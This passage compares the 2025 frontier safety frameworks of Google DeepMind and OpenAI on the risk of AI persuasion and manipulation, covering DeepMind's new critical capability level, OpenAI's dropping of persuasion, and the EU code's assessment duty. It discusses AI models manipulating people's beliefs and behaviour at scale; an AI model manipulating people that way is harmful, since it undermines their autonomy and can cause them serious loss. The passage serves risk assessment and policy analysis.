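In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A critical capability level is the point at which a model might cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this one if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and if that misuse could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people,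 and that it would keep investing in ways to measure the risk.

Both companies revise these documents, so the comparison applies to the 2025 versions. It also exaggerates their differences. Both frameworks reserve their strictest scrutiny for harm on a very large scale, which would not include a chatbot that talks one pensioner out of her savings. Article 5 of the AI Act might prohibit such a chatbot.

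The disagreement is about whether persuasion could ever cause harm on the scale of a cyberattack. Persuasion fits poorly with OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because it usually works slowly and its effects often fade. The eight-week field experiment supports that view, but models did beat champion debaters in conversation. Google DeepMind's threshold is based on what a model could do if someone deliberately misused it, and testing for that is a small burden compared with the harm of missing it. The evidence so far supports continuing to measure persuasion more than it supports treating it as an emergency.

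OpenAI still has to do some of this measuring. It signed the EU's code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, and the code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation for their most capable models.
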